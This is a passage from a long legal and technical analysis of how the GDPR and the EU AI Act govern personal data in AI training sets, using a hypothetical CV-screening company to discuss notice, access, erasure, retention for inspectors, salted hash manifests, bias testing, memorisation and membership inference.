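She can't exercise her rights over a dataset she has never heard of. Article 13 applies when an organisation collects data directly from her. The hospital group had to tell her in 2019 what it would do with her application, and again before using it for a new purpose, such as giving it to a software company. Article 14 applies to the screening company, which got her CV from someone else. It has a month at most to tell her that it has the CV, why it has it, and who supplied it.

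Article 14(5)(b) lifts this duty if informing people is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. The EDPB's draft *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026) address this exception for data that software has collected from websites. They cover private organisations that scrape such data to train generative AI, or that reuse a dataset someone else scraped. The screener only produces scores, so the guidelines do not directly cover it, but they interpret the same Article 14.

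Sidley's *What Do the European Data Protection Board's Web Scraping Guidelines Mean* (2026) describes two examples from the draft that show when the exception applies. A developer that collects 20 years of online posts by thousands or millions of people, without direct identifiers, probably doesn't have to contact each of them. A developer that uses two years of posts from a closed group of 5,000 identifiable people probably has to contact every member. PPC Land's *EDPB blocks AI firms from using consent as an excuse to scrape* (2026) reports that the second dataset includes names and email addresses.

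The screening company's data covers about as many people as the first developer's, but like the second developer, the company has contact details, at least when the employers' files arrive. It could email the applicants before removing their addresses, or pay the employers to email them. Some addresses from 2016 would no longer work, but that is a weak reason not to write to the rest. The broker's profiles may be different if they never included contact details.

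A developer that relies on the exception must still publish a privacy notice. Privacy World's *Regulating the irreversible* (2026), a critique by lawyers at Squire Patton Boggs, objects that such a notice is "addressed to everyone and, in practice, read by no one". The objection is sound, because the applicant has no reason to visit the website of a company she doesn't know exists. The lawyers also think the EDPB essentially reserves the exception for archiving, research and statistics, but that is hard to reconcile with the EDPB's example of the 20 years of posts.

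Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) supervises many of the largest technology companies because their European headquarters are in Ireland. Between 2021 and 2025 it dealt with about 180 AI products and services from companies including LinkedIn, Google and OpenAI (DPC, 2026). Transparency was an issue in 72% of its supervision decisions (Woollacott, 2026). The DPC criticised notices that were hard to find or that described features people did not use. It also told companies that they can't make up for missing information after they have started processing data.

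Some companies had deliberately withheld information, for example to keep fraudsters from learning how to evade detection. The screening company might also fear that applicants would game its scores. That fear could justify keeping its scoring method secret, but it would hardly justify withholding whose CVs it trained on.

The 72% comes from a particular group of companies. The Data Protection Commission's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026) describes supervision as a voluntary process that is separate from formal inquiries and mostly happens before launch. A start-up selling CV software might do better or worse than they did.

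People can also end up in a dataset through someone else's decision. In December 2026, Ireland's Data Protection Commission reported that several companies had planned to train on private messages that their AI agents could read. Anyone who had written to a user of such an agent could have been included without knowing it. The commission said the companies have promised not to train on these messages (*DPC statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools*, 2026).

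### Copies, recipients and sources

If nobody tells her, she can ask. Two rulings by the EU Court of Justice have made the answers under Article 15 more useful.

In case C-154/21, a man asked the Austrian postal company who had received his data, and it named only categories, such as advertisers and charities. The Court ruled in January 2023 that a controller must disclose the recipients' actual identities when asked, unless it can't identify them or can show that the request is manifestly unfounded or excessive. The hospital group must therefore name the screening company if the applicant asks who received her CV.

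CNIL's *Respect and facilitate the exercise of data subjects' rights* (2024), a draft from the French regulator, applies the ruling to training datasets. It recommends that an organisation sharing a dataset with many others record who each recipient is and what they accessed. If anyone can download the dataset freely, the organisation may only be able to name categories of recipients.

In Case C-487/21, a credit agency had sent a man a summary of his data. The Court ruled in May 2023 that a copy must reproduce the data faithfully and intelligibly, and that he could have extracts from documents or databases if he needed them to exercise his other rights. The screening company should therefore show the applicant her record, including the interview outcome, because otherwise she couldn't discover that the outcome was wrong. Telling her only that it holds "career history" isn't enough. The company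 may black out a referee's phone number, because the right to a copy must not harm other people.

Under Article 15(1)(g), she is also entitled to "any available information" about the source of data that the company did not collect from her. The word "available" weakens this right, because a company that never asked the broker where its profiles came from has less to tell her than one that did.

### Correcting, objecting and deleting

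Suppose the hospital group invited her to an interview and she declined because she had found another job. If the hospital group's file shows only that no interview took place, the company may have labelled her as someone the recruiter passed over. That label would be wrong, because the company defines it by whether the recruiter invited the candidate, and Article 16 of the GDPR would entitle her to have it corrected.

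She can object under Article 21 if the company relies on legitimate interests to justify the training, which is the legal basis most likely to apply here. She must give reasons related to her own situation, such as a career gap that reveals an illness. The company must then stop using her record unless it can show compelling grounds that override hers, and it would have difficulty showing that it needs one CV out of a million. If it can't show such grounds, Article 17 requires it to erase the record.

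The company must also recognise her when the hospital group sends its next file, or it will start using her CV again. The French regulator suggests "rejection lists" of people who have objected to scraping, and the screening company could keep a similar list. The list would itself identify the people who objected, but the company could limit that risk by storing a hash of each person's email address, computed with a secret key, instead of the address itself.

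If the hospital group deletes her application at her request, Article 19 of the GDPR requires it to tell the screening company, unless that is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. The screening company does not have to tell the hospital group if it deletes her record first, because Article 19 covers only recipients of the data and the hospital group was the supplier. She would therefore do well to write to both.

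### Why removing names cuts both ways

If a company removes names and contact details before training, anyone who steals the training set will have more trouble telling whose CV is whose. This protects the people in it, but it also makes it harder for the company to find a person's record when she asks for it.

Article 11 deals with this conflict. A controller that does not need to identify people does not have to keep or collect identifying details just to comply with the GDPR. If it can show that it cannot identify her, the rights in Articles 15 to 20 do not apply unless she supplies information that lets it do so. CNIL's *Ensuring and facilitating the exercise of data subjects' rights* (2026), the later version of the French guidance, gives the example of photographs with blurred faces. Their owner does not have to keep the originals so that people can find themselves.

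The rule is sensible because, without it, every company that trained on personal data would have a reason to keep an index of names, even though most of the people in it would never make a request.

But the company can't rely on Article 11 just because its training table has no name column. If it still has the employers' original files with names, it can look her up there. It must also consider any information she offers to help find her data. The French regulator accepts an image or an online username as additional information, and allows a company to demand proof that the data are hers only if it has reasonable doubts.

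The 2024 draft added another limit. A company that justifies training on people's data partly by giving them an easy way to object may need to keep enough information to recognise those who object.

### Searching a million CVs

The easiest search is for an exact match on a unique identifier, such as the application number in the hospital group's confirmation email. An email address works nearly as well if she remembers which one she used in 2019.

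Names are less reliable. She may have married and changed her name since, or a program may have changed "Wójcik" to "Wojcik". Software can allow for small differences by counting the letters that differ between two names, but this won't connect a maiden name to a married one. Many people also share a name, and a careless match could give her a stranger's work history, which would itself be a data breach.

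A standard method, which the statisticians Ivan Fellegi and Alan Sunter published in 1969, combines several details. For each detail, let m be the chance that it agrees in two records of the same person, and u the chance that it agrees in records of two different people. Then, for a record that agrees on every detail:

odds that the record is hers = starting odds × (m₁/u₁) × (m₂/u₂) × …

Suppose one applicant in 200 has her surname, one in 40 her graduation year and one in 500 her home town. Because of misspellings and missing entries, two records of the same person agree on these details only 90%, 95% and 80% of the time. Dividing these rates by the shares of applicants gives ratios of 180, 38 and 400. If the training set contains one record of her, the starting odds that any given record is hers are 1 to 999,999. The company can improve these odds by searching only the hospital group's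 perhaps 2,200 applications from 2019.

| Details that agree | Chance the record is hers, searching all million | Chance, searching the hospital group's 2019 applications |
|---|---|---|
| Surname, graduation year and home town | 73% | 99.9% |
| Graduation year and home town only | 1.5% | 87% |

These figures assume that the details are independent and equally common everywhere. But a hospital attracts many local applicants, and if one in 50 came from her town, the 87% would fall to 41%.

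Even so, the difference between the columns shows how much it helps to know which employer supplied each record. The provenance records that the AI Act requires for inspectors could therefore help an applicant find her CV, but also help a nosy colleague find it if he knows her home town and graduation year and that she applied to the hospital in 2019.

CVs also mention people who never applied. A former manager might appear as a referee in 30 of them, and a search of the name column would miss all of these mentions. The company would have to search the full text, perhaps with software that recognises names, and then work out which "Anna Nowak" each CV refers to.

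Images are even harder to search. To find a face, a program turns each face into a list of numbers and looks for similar lists. Using such a program to identify people involves processing biometric data, which the GDPR specially protects, and the program would have to scan every face in the training data to answer one person's request.

In *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems*, Hong and colleagues (2025) audited 0.1% of DataComp CommonPool, a public collection of 12.8 billion images and captions from the web. They found images of passports, credit cards and birth certificates, as well as over 800 CVs and cover letters that they could connect to real people. The collection's makers had used software to blur faces, but Hong and colleagues estimated that it had missed 102 million.

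The owner of one of those CVs could find it by searching the captions only if a caption included her name. Otherwise, someone would have to run text recognition on billions of images. The blurring made most people harder to recognise, including by themselves, but left millions of others exposed.

Lawyers disagree about how much effort a company must put into such a search. Mondaq's *The new guidelines on data access requests* describes a common view that a company need only take reasonable and proportionate steps, but notes that draft EU guidelines rejected any such limit. The disagreement matters more for the owner of a collection like CommonPool than for the screening company, which can search a million text records in seconds.

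### Must a scraper keep every web address?

For text from the web, a page's URL may be the best way to find someone. A person often knows which pages mention her, and a developer with an index of URLs could look up its copies of those pages.

The French regulator has softened its position on this. In its July 2024 draft, it said that developers that scrape the web "must retain the domain names, but also the URLs" so that they can give them to anyone who asks. Developers that combine several datasets had to be able to tell each person where their data came from or, if that was impossible, list all the sources.

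In the version dated January 2026, the regulator says the GDPR does not require information on each URL. Developers must still have "sufficient documentation" of their sources, and how much is sufficient depends on the case. An index of URLs is now one way to meet this standard.

There is a good practical argument for the stricter version. Unless the applicant knows which page a developer copied, she can't ask that page's owner to take it down, and the next developer may copy it too. Storing the URLs is hardly an obstacle, since a billion of them at 80 characters each take up only 80 GB.

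The later version follows the wording of the law more closely. Article 15 gives people a right only to available information, and Article 11 does not require a company to keep identifying details just to answer requests. URLs can be identifying details too, because the address of a profile page often contains the person's name. A full list of URLs could therefore amount to a register of the people in the dataset.

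The later version is probably the better reading of the GDPR, though it leaves the applicant worse off. She might receive a list of thousands of websites without learning which one had her CV. A developer also can't easily tell from the phrase "sufficient documentation" when it has recorded enough.

Under the EDPB's draft guidelines, published six months later, developers that rely on the exception to individual notice should similarly list their sources as fully as possible. Sidley describes a searchable list of domain names and URLs, with collection dates, as good practice. For a purchased dataset, good practice includes giving contact details for the organisation that first collected the data.

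The EDPB also recommends that developers map and inventory data before collecting it, so that they don't take more than they need, and that they use timestamps to keep data accurate. Timestamps could also help the applicant find out whether a developer copied her CV before or after she corrected it.

Privacy World objects that developers can't make an inventory of data they have not yet seen. This is a fair criticism when a crawler follows links with no fixed boundary. The developer may not know which people appear on the pages, but its crawler can easily record which pages it visited and when. Much of the objection therefore no longer applies if the inventory lists sources rather than people.

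The draft also encourages developers to let people opt out before collection begins, according to Reed Smith's *EDPB web scraping guidelines for AI* (2026). Developers then don't have to find a person who opted out in the finished dataset, but that person must know in advance who plans to scrape her data. The consultation on the draft closed on 30 October 2026, and Reed Smith did not expect a final version before the end of the year.

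### One request, two answers

The applicant first asks the hospital group who has received her application, and the group names the screening company. She then writes to the company, giving her current and former surnames, her application number and a list of her past jobs. The company finds two records.

| | Hospital group's record | Broker's record |
|---|---|---|
| How the company finds it | Her application number | Her former surname and three past employers |
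| Copy she receives | The text of her CV, the numbers computed from it and the outcome "not interviewed" | A career profile and the job it led to |
| Source | The hospital group's careers site | The broker, with no earlier source |
| Date the company obtained it | March 2025 | June 2025 |
| What she can do next | Correct the outcome, object, or ask the hospital group why it shared her application | Object, or ask the broker where it got the profile |

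The hospital group's record is easy to find because the company kept the application number through every step of its pipeline. If an engineer had dropped that column, the company would have had to search by her surname and other details. It might have found several possible matches and asked her for more information.

The broker's record takes more work. Suppose two profiles have the same surname and similar careers. The company asks her for the years she spent in each job, which rules out one profile. It should not send her both profiles and let her choose, because one belongs to someone else.

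She now has to pursue the broker herself. The broker must tell her what it knows about the source, but it may reply that it bought the profile from another broker, and she would then have to write to that one. She can trace the data no further than the first company that has kept no record or does not answer.

The French regulator's guidance would make this harder for the screening company to excuse. In the guidance's example, a company that reuses a medical dataset must keep information on the source and, where possible, a way to contact it. The screening company can meet that standard by naming the broker. But under the GDPR's accountability principle, it must also be able to show that it uses the profiles lawfully, which will be difficult if it knows nothing about how the broker obtained them.

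From December 2027 the AI Act should help her indirectly, because it will require the company to deal with the origin of its data. Whatever the company learns about the profiles will become available information that she can request under the GDPR.

The EDPB's draft guidelines leave out brokers that scrape data only to sell it. EPIC, an American privacy group, criticised this in its reply to the consultation, because many of the recommended precautions must be taken before the data is collected, so a later buyer cannot take them. The GDPR still applies to these brokers, but they would have no specific guidance on recording where they found the applicant's data, which is the step that matters most to her.

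### The proposed changes to the GDPR

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, which would amend the GDPR. It is separate from the proposal that became the AI Act's amending Regulation in July 2026. The GDPR changes were still a proposal in late November 2026, when *Compliance experts warn EU AI proposal could weaken data privacy* (Kitson, 2026) reported on a survey of 114 senior compliance professionals in Ireland's financial sector. Of these, 64% opposed letting organisations use personal data for AI without first obtaining consent.

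The change would be smaller than that question suggests, because companies can already train on personal data without consent if they have a legitimate interest that outweighs the interests of the people concerned. The Commission's text would state explicitly that developing and operating AI can be such an interest. In return, it would give people an unconditional right to object. The applicant could then object without explaining her career gap, but the company would still have to find her record before it could stop using it.

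Another part of the proposal could leave her with no rights against the company. The Commission wanted to specify that information is not personal data for an organisation that can't identify the person, even if someone else can. If the hospital group replaced names with codes and kept the key, the screening company might argue that it holds no personal data and owes her no answer. The Court of Justice had already ruled in *EDPS v SRB* in September 2025 that coded data are not always personal data for everyone who receives them. But the company's argument should fail if her home town and graduation year are enough to pick her out.

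The Commission also proposed letting controllers refuse access requests, or charge for them, when people abuse the right for purposes other than protecting their data. This could affect an applicant who wants her record as evidence in a discrimination case. She does not currently have to give a reason for her request. The Parliament and the Council can still change or reject any of these proposals.

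## Keeping training data for inspectors and deleting it for individuals

Suppose the woman who applied in 2019 objects to the use of her CV, and the screening company erases it in the third year after the screener goes on sale. In the fifth year, an AI Act inspector asks to see the training data. The company can no longer produce her record, and it may have deleted many others. Whether it has broken the AI Act depends on whether it had to keep the data.

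### Must the provider keep the datasets?

The documents that Article 18 of the AI Act requires the provider to keep for ten years do not include training data. Yet Article 74(12) gives market surveillance authorities full access to the datasets "used for the development" of a high-risk system. The authorities would have nothing to access if the provider had deleted those datasets soon after launch.

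This is the main argument for an implied duty to keep the data. Article 10 also sets quality criteria for the datasets, and a written description is poor proof that the data met them. Inspectors can demand source code only after tests based on the data and documentation have proved insufficient, so lawmakers apparently expected the data to be available.

The text better supports the opposite reading. The Act sets retention periods for documents and logs but none for datasets, so an implied duty to keep datasets would have no clear end. Article 17 requires providers to have a data retention procedure but lets them decide how long to keep the data. Article 75a lets the AI Office order a company to preserve data, a power it would hardly need if every provider already had to do so. The Commission also considered requiring datasets to be stored in its earlier White Paper, but left the idea out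 of its proposal.

The better reading is that inspectors may see whatever datasets the provider still has. Deleting data early is still risky, because the provider must be able to show an authority that its system complies, and a company with no data and a datasheet with little detail may fail to do so. Deleting data after an investigation has begun would look like obstruction.

### Storage limits and the exceptions to erasure

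Article 5(1)(e) of the GDPR, the principle of storage limitation, allows a controller to keep personal data in identifiable form only as long as its purposes require. The GDPR sets no number of years. Once training is over, the company needs a continuing reason to hold a million CVs, such as the need to correct a bias that appears after launch or to retrain the model. The possibility that an inspector will ask to see them is a weaker reason, because it has no end date and would justify keeping almost anything.

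Even if the company is allowed to keep the dataset, it may have to erase one person's record. Article 17(3)(b) of the GDPR makes an exception to erasure where the controller needs the data to comply with a legal obligation under EU or national law. If Article 74(12) of the AI Act did imply a duty to keep datasets, the company could cite that duty and refuse to erase the applicant's record.

That refusal would be hard to defend. Under Recital 41 of the GDPR, a law that serves as a legal basis for using personal data should be clear, precise and foreseeable. A duty that lawyers have to infer from an inspector's right of access is none of these. But if the AI Office explicitly ordered a company to preserve the dataset behind a hiring tool, the company could probably decline to erase a record until the order ended.

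Point (e) covers data that a controller needs to establish, exercise or defend legal claims. If the man who scored 31 has sued for discrimination, the company may need the training data for its defence, but it would have to explain why the case depends on this woman's CV. A general fear of lawsuits can't be enough, because any company could cite it to refuse any request. If the woman needs the record for a claim of her own, Article 18 of the GDPR lets her ask the company to set it aside instead of deleting it.

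If the two laws conflicted, the GDPR would prevail, because under Article 2(7) the AI Act "shall not affect" the GDPR, without prejudice to Articles 4a and 59. Those two articles allow special uses of personal data but require deletion afterwards, so they don't help a company that wants to keep data. A clear duty to retain data would not conflict with the GDPR, which makes an exception for legal obligations. A conflict would arise only if the duty were too vague to qualify for that exception, and the company should then erase the record.

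The fines also give companies more reason to delete data than to keep it. For a company with a turnover of €8 million, the AI Act's maximum fine for breaking the data rules is €240,000. The GDPR's maximum for violating its basic principles or people's rights is €20 million or 4% of turnover, whichever is higher, with no lower cap for small firms. An actual fine must be proportionate and would be far smaller, but a cautious lawyer would still worry more about keeping too much data than too little.

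### Sensitive data for bias tests

To find out whether the screener marks down disabled applicants, the company has to know who is disabled. Health is one of the special categories of personal data, along with ethnic origin, religion, trade union membership and a few others, which the GDPR bars organisations from using unless a specific exception applies. (Sex and age are not on the list, so a comparison of men and women needs no such exception.)

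Article 10(5) of the original AI Act contained an exception for bias testing, but only for providers of high-risk systems. In 2026 the European Parliament and Council replaced it with Article 4a, which also covers deployers and the providers of other AI systems and models. Recital 9 of the amending Regulation explains that providers should be able to use the exception before their high-risk duties begin, so that they can prepare.

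The company must meet six conditions to use it:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job.
- The company limits reuse of the sensitive data and protects them with up-to-date measures, including pseudonymisation.
- It controls and documents who has access.
- No other party receives or sees the data.
- It deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
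- It records why it strictly needed the sensitive data and why other data would not have worked.

The ban on access by others can hardly apply to inspectors, because Article 74 entitles them to see the datasets. But it might well exclude private auditors, which would be awkward for a company that wants an outside check.

For high-risk systems, the Commission's draft of Article 4a required only that the use of sensitive data be "necessary", a looser standard than in the final text. *EDPB-EDPS Joint Opinion 1/2026* (2026) supported the wider exception in principle but asked lawmakers to restore strict necessity for everyone who relies on it. It also asked them to limit the exception for other systems to sufficiently serious risks and to give examples. Lawmakers restored strict necessity, restricted the wider exception to biases that threaten health, safety or fundamental rights or lead to unlawful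 discrimination, and added the example of tools that score applications for public permits. The opinion did not discuss what evidence of a bias test should be kept after its data is deleted.

For example, suppose 4,000 applicants agree to answer a question about disability, and 300 say they are disabled. The screener puts 12% of the disabled applicants above the cut-off and 20% of the others. After the company adjusts the model, the figures are 18% and 20%. The company considers the bias corrected, so it deletes the answers.

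An inspector in year five can't repeat the test. But if the company has kept the group sizes along with the percentages, the inspector can work out how far chance might have affected the result:

margin of error = 1.96 × √( p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂ )

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two shares, and n₁ and n₂ are the sizes of the groups. With 300 disabled applicants and 3,700 others, the margin is about 4.5 percentage points. The real gap could be anywhere from 6.5 points against disabled applicants to 2.5 points in their favour, so the test did not establish that the bias was gone. The inspector can reach that conclusion without seeing any individual answers. But no one can now find out whether disabled women fared worse than disabled men unless the company counted them separately at the time.

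It is also unclear when a company has "corrected" a bias in a model that it retrains every spring. The safest course is to treat each release as a separate test and collect new answers for each.

### The manifest after an erasure

The inspector's findings in year five depend on how the company built its manifest. If it hashed whole files, removing the woman's row from the hospital group's file of 20,000 applications changed that file's hash, and the inspector can't distinguish a lawful erasure from tampering. If it hashed each record, the other 999,999 records still match their hashes, and only the woman's manifest entry has no matching record.

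If the company deleted her line too, the remaining hashes would no longer combine into the root hash that it deposited on the day of training. Keeping her hash preserves the root, but then anyone with the exact text can still use it to confirm that she was in the training set. They can also do this if the company deletes her hash and keeps only the combined hash one level up the tree, because they can hash the text, combine the result with the neighbouring hash, and check for a match.

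The company can avoid this if it hashed each record together with a separate secret random value, called a salt. When the woman asks for erasure, the company destroys her CV and her salt but keeps the hash, so the root still matches. Someone who has her exact CV would then have to guess the salt to match the CV to the hash. A 128-bit salt has 2¹²⁸ possible values, and trying them all at a trillion guesses a second would take about ten billion billion years. The company keeps the salts for the other records, so the inspector can still check them.

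The rest of her line in the manifest can still identify her. The company has to delete her application number, because the hospital group may be able to look it up. If the company sorted the manifest by application number, the numbers before and after hers still reveal it. Someone could also match an erasure date next to the hash to her letter in the company's correspondence. It would be better to put the lines in random order and record only the number of erasures each month.

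Deleting one record in a million makes no practical difference to a test for discrimination, but deleting thousands might, particularly if people with career gaps object more often than others. A dishonest company could also delete inconvenient records and claim that people had asked it to. The inspector could catch this by comparing the number of empty lines with the number of requests.

The company has four main options for what to keep.

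| Design | What is left of her after year three | What the inspector can check in year five | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full archive | Nothing, if the company finds every copy | Almost anything, including patterns nobody had thought to measure | Names and work histories of nearly a million people in storage for years |
| Pseudonymised archive | Nothing, if the company can still find her coded record | Nearly the same | Still personal data for the company; without the key, it may not find her |
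| Salted hashes only | A hash that nobody can match to her | Whether a CV that someone else has kept was in the dataset | No use for finding bias |
| Summary statistics only | Her share in the totals | Only what the company chose to count | Small groups can expose individuals |

The EDPB's draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (July 2026) warn that techniques exist for extracting information about individuals from statistics on groups. Erasing a person's data can make this easier. If a table showed three applicants from one village, one of them invited to interview, and the corrected table shows two, one of them invited, comparing the tables reveals that the person removed was not invited. The company should therefore merge small groups and avoid keeping both the old and new versions of a table after an erasure.

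Producing the statistics does not by itself satisfy storage limitation, because the company still holds the CVs. The company also needs a legal basis for turning CVs into anonymous figures if it does so for a new purpose, as the legal blog Inside Privacy notes. From December 2027, the duty to examine training data for bias should provide that basis for ordinary personal data.

A combination works better than any single design. The company could keep a pseudonymised archive for a limited time, perhaps until a year or two after it withdraws the release, and hold the key separately so that it can answer requests. It could keep the salted manifest and a broad set of statistics, with group sizes, for the ten years that it must keep the documentation. An inspector who arrives after the archive has been deleted can still run test CVs through the model, but can no longer use the old data to investigate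 a new question. That loss matters because the hospital researchers found the flaw in the care software by examining patients' records in a way its makers had not.

### Is the leftover hash personal data?

If the hash left in the manifest is still the woman's personal data, the company has not fully erased her record. The Court of Justice set out the test in its September 2025 judgment in *EDPS v SRB* (C-413/23 P). The Single Resolution Board, the EU agency that deals with failing banks, had collected comments from people affected by one of its decisions. It replaced their names with codes and sent the comments to the consultancy Deloitte. According to the law firm William Fry, the Board kept the identifying information and Deloitte had no access to the key.

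The Court held that such coding can in some circumstances prevent anyone but the controller from identifying people. The same data can therefore be personal for one organisation and anonymous for another, depending on whether each has means of identification that it is reasonably likely to use. For the data to be anonymous, the likelihood of identification must be insignificant in reality, but it does not have to be zero.

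Under this test, an unsalted hash is probably still personal data. The hospital group may have the original CV, and the company could run it through the old cleaning code, hash it and compare the result with the stored hash. The EDPB cautions against relying on the company's lack of motivation to do this, because that is hard to prove and can change. A contract with the hospital group wouldn't settle the matter either, because the draft treats a contractual ban as weaker than a ban in law and useful only as a supplement to technical measures.

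Once the salt is gone, neither the company, the inspector nor the hospital group can link a salted hash to anyone, provided that no backup holds a copy of the salt and nothing else in the manifest line identifies the person. Under the EDPB's draft, data are safely anonymous if they pass three tests: no one can isolate a record, link it to other data or infer something from it. A manifest line belongs to a single person, so it might fail the first test. If it does, the company must ask whether anyone could use the line to single that person out and treat them differently. It is hard to see how anyone could do so with a random number and the name of a large employer. The EDPB took comments on the draft until 30 October 2026 and may change it, so this conclusion is provisional.

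The judgment is less helpful for a pseudonymised archive. As long as the company has the key, the archive is personal data for the company. Moving it to an outside storage firm doesn't change this, because under the draft, when one organisation handles data for another, whether the data is personal depends on the position of the one in charge. Even if the company destroys the key, the data might still be personal, as a home town and a graduation year can single someone out.

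The Court also rejected the Board's argument that it did not have to tell people about Deloitte if the comments were anonymous to Deloitte. Whether a controller must name recipients depends on whether the data are personal for the controller when it collects them. A hospital group that plans to send coded applications to the screening company must therefore tell applicants, even if the company could never identify them.

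### The joint guidelines

In November 2025 the head of the EDPS expected the Commission and the EDPB to issue their joint guidelines on the AI Act and the GDPR early the next year (Bertuzzi and Brandstätter, 2025, *Guidelines on EU AI Act and GDPR interplay ready early next year*). By March 2026 an EU official was promising a draft for consultation "in the coming months" and said the work would not wait for lawmakers to finish amending the two laws (Bertuzzi, 2026, *EU guidance on AI Act, GDPR interplay won’t wait for amendments*). In June, Roccia (2026, *A view from Brussels*) thought a draft could come soon and a final version by the end of the year. The two bodies had apparently still not published a draft by early December 2026.

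Pažereckaitė, Geering and Roccia's *AI Act and GDPR Interplay*, the slides for a June conference session with an EDPB legal officer, lists the topics planned for the guidelines: transparency, risk assessment, accountability and responsibility in the supply chain, bias detection, and decisions made by AI. The list does not mention how long providers should keep training data, though this could come up under accountability or bias detection. Pažereckaitė expected the guidelines to include concrete examples.

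## Personal data inside a trained model, and how it can be removed

When the screening company erased the 2019 applicant's CV from its dataset, the screener's parameters did not change. Her GDPR rights apply to those parameters only if they contain personal data about her.

### Two answers from 2024

In July 2024 Hamburg's data protection authority, the HmbBfDI, concluded in *Large Language Models and Personal Data* that language models store no personal data. The paper drew three consequences from this: merely storing a language model is not processing under the GDPR; people can exercise their rights over an AI system's inputs and outputs, but not over the model itself; and if a developer broke the GDPR in training a model, others may still use it.

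Before a language model processes text, software cuts it into tokens. The name "Mia Müller" becomes "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller", fragments that also occur in many other words. The model's parameters reflect how likely one fragment is to follow another in a given context. A fragment like "ller" does not single out anyone. The HmbBfDI contrasted such fragments with identifiers that the EU Court of Justice has treated as personal data, such as IP addresses and vehicle identification numbers, which serve to single out a person or a person's property.

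This argument would also imply that a CV in an ordinary text file is not personal data, since its letters occur in millions of other files. The CV is personal data because of the order of those letters. If a model reliably completes the applicant's CV from its first two lines, its parameters must contain that order in some form.

The HmbBfDI also argued that, in such cases, a match with the training data can be a coincidence, and checking it requires access to that data. Extracting text takes expertise and time, and could break German law if the attacker gets around technical protections. The Court counts only means of identification that are lawful and don't take disproportionate effort. One research team had put the cost of its attack at $200, but the HmbBfDI objected that this covered only the queries, not the expertise or the comparison with nine terabytes of text. The HmbBfDI's account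 is reasonable for an ordinary user, but less reassuring about a well-funded attacker or the tools that may soon be available.

Five months later the EDPB came to a different conclusion. According to the EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), personal data may remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters, and information can relate to a person even in a form that only a machine can read. A model trained on personal data is therefore anonymous only if two likelihoods are "insignificant" for "any data subject":

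1. the likelihood of "direct (including probabilistic) extraction" of personal data about people whose data the developer used for training
2. the likelihood of obtaining such data from queries, "intentionally or not"

Both must take account of "all the means reasonably likely to be used" by the controller or another person. Slides from the EDPB (2025) paraphrase the standard as "very unlikely", which omits the words "any data subject". Those words rule out averaging the risk across people, so a model that reveals one applicant's personal data fails the test even if it protects the other 999,999.

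Direct extraction means getting data out of a model's parameters with little or no use of the query interface, so a company can't pass just by restricting what users may ask. An authority may still demand less resistance to attack from a model that only employees can use than from one that anyone can download. Some models can't pass at all, such as one fine-tuned to imitate a particular person's voice.

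The controller has to supply the evidence. The authority will look at how the controller chose its sources, what personal data it removed before training, how it trained the model and which attacks it tested the model against. Ideally, the documentation describes the protective measures for each data source, including relevant URLs. If the authority can't confirm that the measures were effective, it may find a breach of the accountability principle. The screening company would have difficulty documenting this for the broker's 200,000 profiles, because it doesn't know what protection, if any, the people in them had before it bought the profiles.

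Hamburg has since moved towards the EDPB's position. In May 2025, as Meta prepared to train on Europeans' public posts, the HmbBfDI warned users in *Meta starts AI training with personal data* (2025) that training data is "irrevocably incorporated" into AI models. This warning is hard to reconcile with the 2024 paper, though it doesn't flatly contradict it, since data can influence a model without being stored in it. Pesch, a law professor, reports in a consultation response, *Stellungnahme zur Konsultation der BfDI zum datenschutzkonformen Umgang mit personenbezogenen Daten* (2025), that according to two independent sources the authority explicitly gave up its earlier view at a court hearing in Cologne. The authority's annual report, *Tätigkeitsbericht Datenschutz 2025*, shows that it assessed LLMoin, a language-model system for Hamburg's civil service, against Opinion 28/2024.

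Opinion outside the authorities remains divided on whether language models are anonymous. *Personenbezug in großen Sprachmodellen* (Bortnikov and Gosten, 2026) analysed 30 responses to a consultation by Germany's federal data protection authority, the BfDI. Two-thirds of the responses said the answer depends on the risk in each case, one-sixth said the models are always anonymous, and one-sixth said they never are. More than half the responses came from business, so these figures don't measure expert opinion, but the majority view is close to the EDPB's.

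### What a model memorises

Memorisation occurs when a trained model retains specific training data in a form that someone can recover. It happens because training reduces the model's error on each record. A model can use a general pattern to predict that "nurse" often follows "registered", but no pattern predicts the last six digits of an applicant's phone number, so the model can only reduce its error on those digits by retaining them. Memorisation is more likely if the same text occurs many times in the data, which is one reason to remove duplicates.

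*Personal Information Parroting in Language Models* (2026) found that models of all sizes repeat personal information to a significant degree. According to Pesch, researchers have extracted training data, including personal data, from every relevant pre-trained language model, though nobody knows how much can be recovered in total. The BfDI (2025) also accepts that language models can reproduce personal information verbatim.

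A short test can easily miss a memorised passage, because a language model chooses its words partly at random. If the chance of getting the phone number in one attempt is p, the chance of getting it at least once in n attempts is

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each attempt has a one in 1,000 chance of revealing the number, a tester who makes 50 attempts has a 5% chance of seeing it, while an attacker who makes 1,000 has a 63% chance. It therefore matters that the EDPB's test includes "probabilistic" extraction.

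A correct answer about someone doesn't prove memorisation either. CNIL points out that the model may have produced the answer from correlations in other data, or the surrounding system may have added it from a web search. In the second case, erasing data from the model wouldn't help.

The screener shows recruiters only a score, but the company fine-tuned the language model inside it on real CVs. If that model can still generate text, someone with a copy of its parameters could enter the opening lines of a CV and see how the model continues them.

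Memorisation could also harm her even if the model outputs no text. Suppose the scoring model has memorised the label that wrongly marks her as someone the recruiter passed over. If she sends nearly the same CV to another employer that uses the screener, the model may give her a low score because of that mistake.

### Testing whether someone was in the data

Membership inference is a statistical test of whether a given record was in a model's training data. The tester must already have the record, so the test does not reveal its contents, but membership can be sensitive in itself. For example, having taken part in a medical study can reveal that someone has the disease (Jebreel and Sánchez, 2026, *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*). The HmbBfDI argued in 2024 that such tests do not show whether a model stores data. The EDPB nevertheless lists membership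 inference among the attacks a controller could test a model against before calling it anonymous.

The leading method is the likelihood-ratio attack, or LiRA. The tester trains many "shadow" models on similar data, some with the applicant's CV and some without it. For each model, the tester notes the probability p that it assigns to her recorded outcome and converts it to

φ = log( p / (1 − p) )

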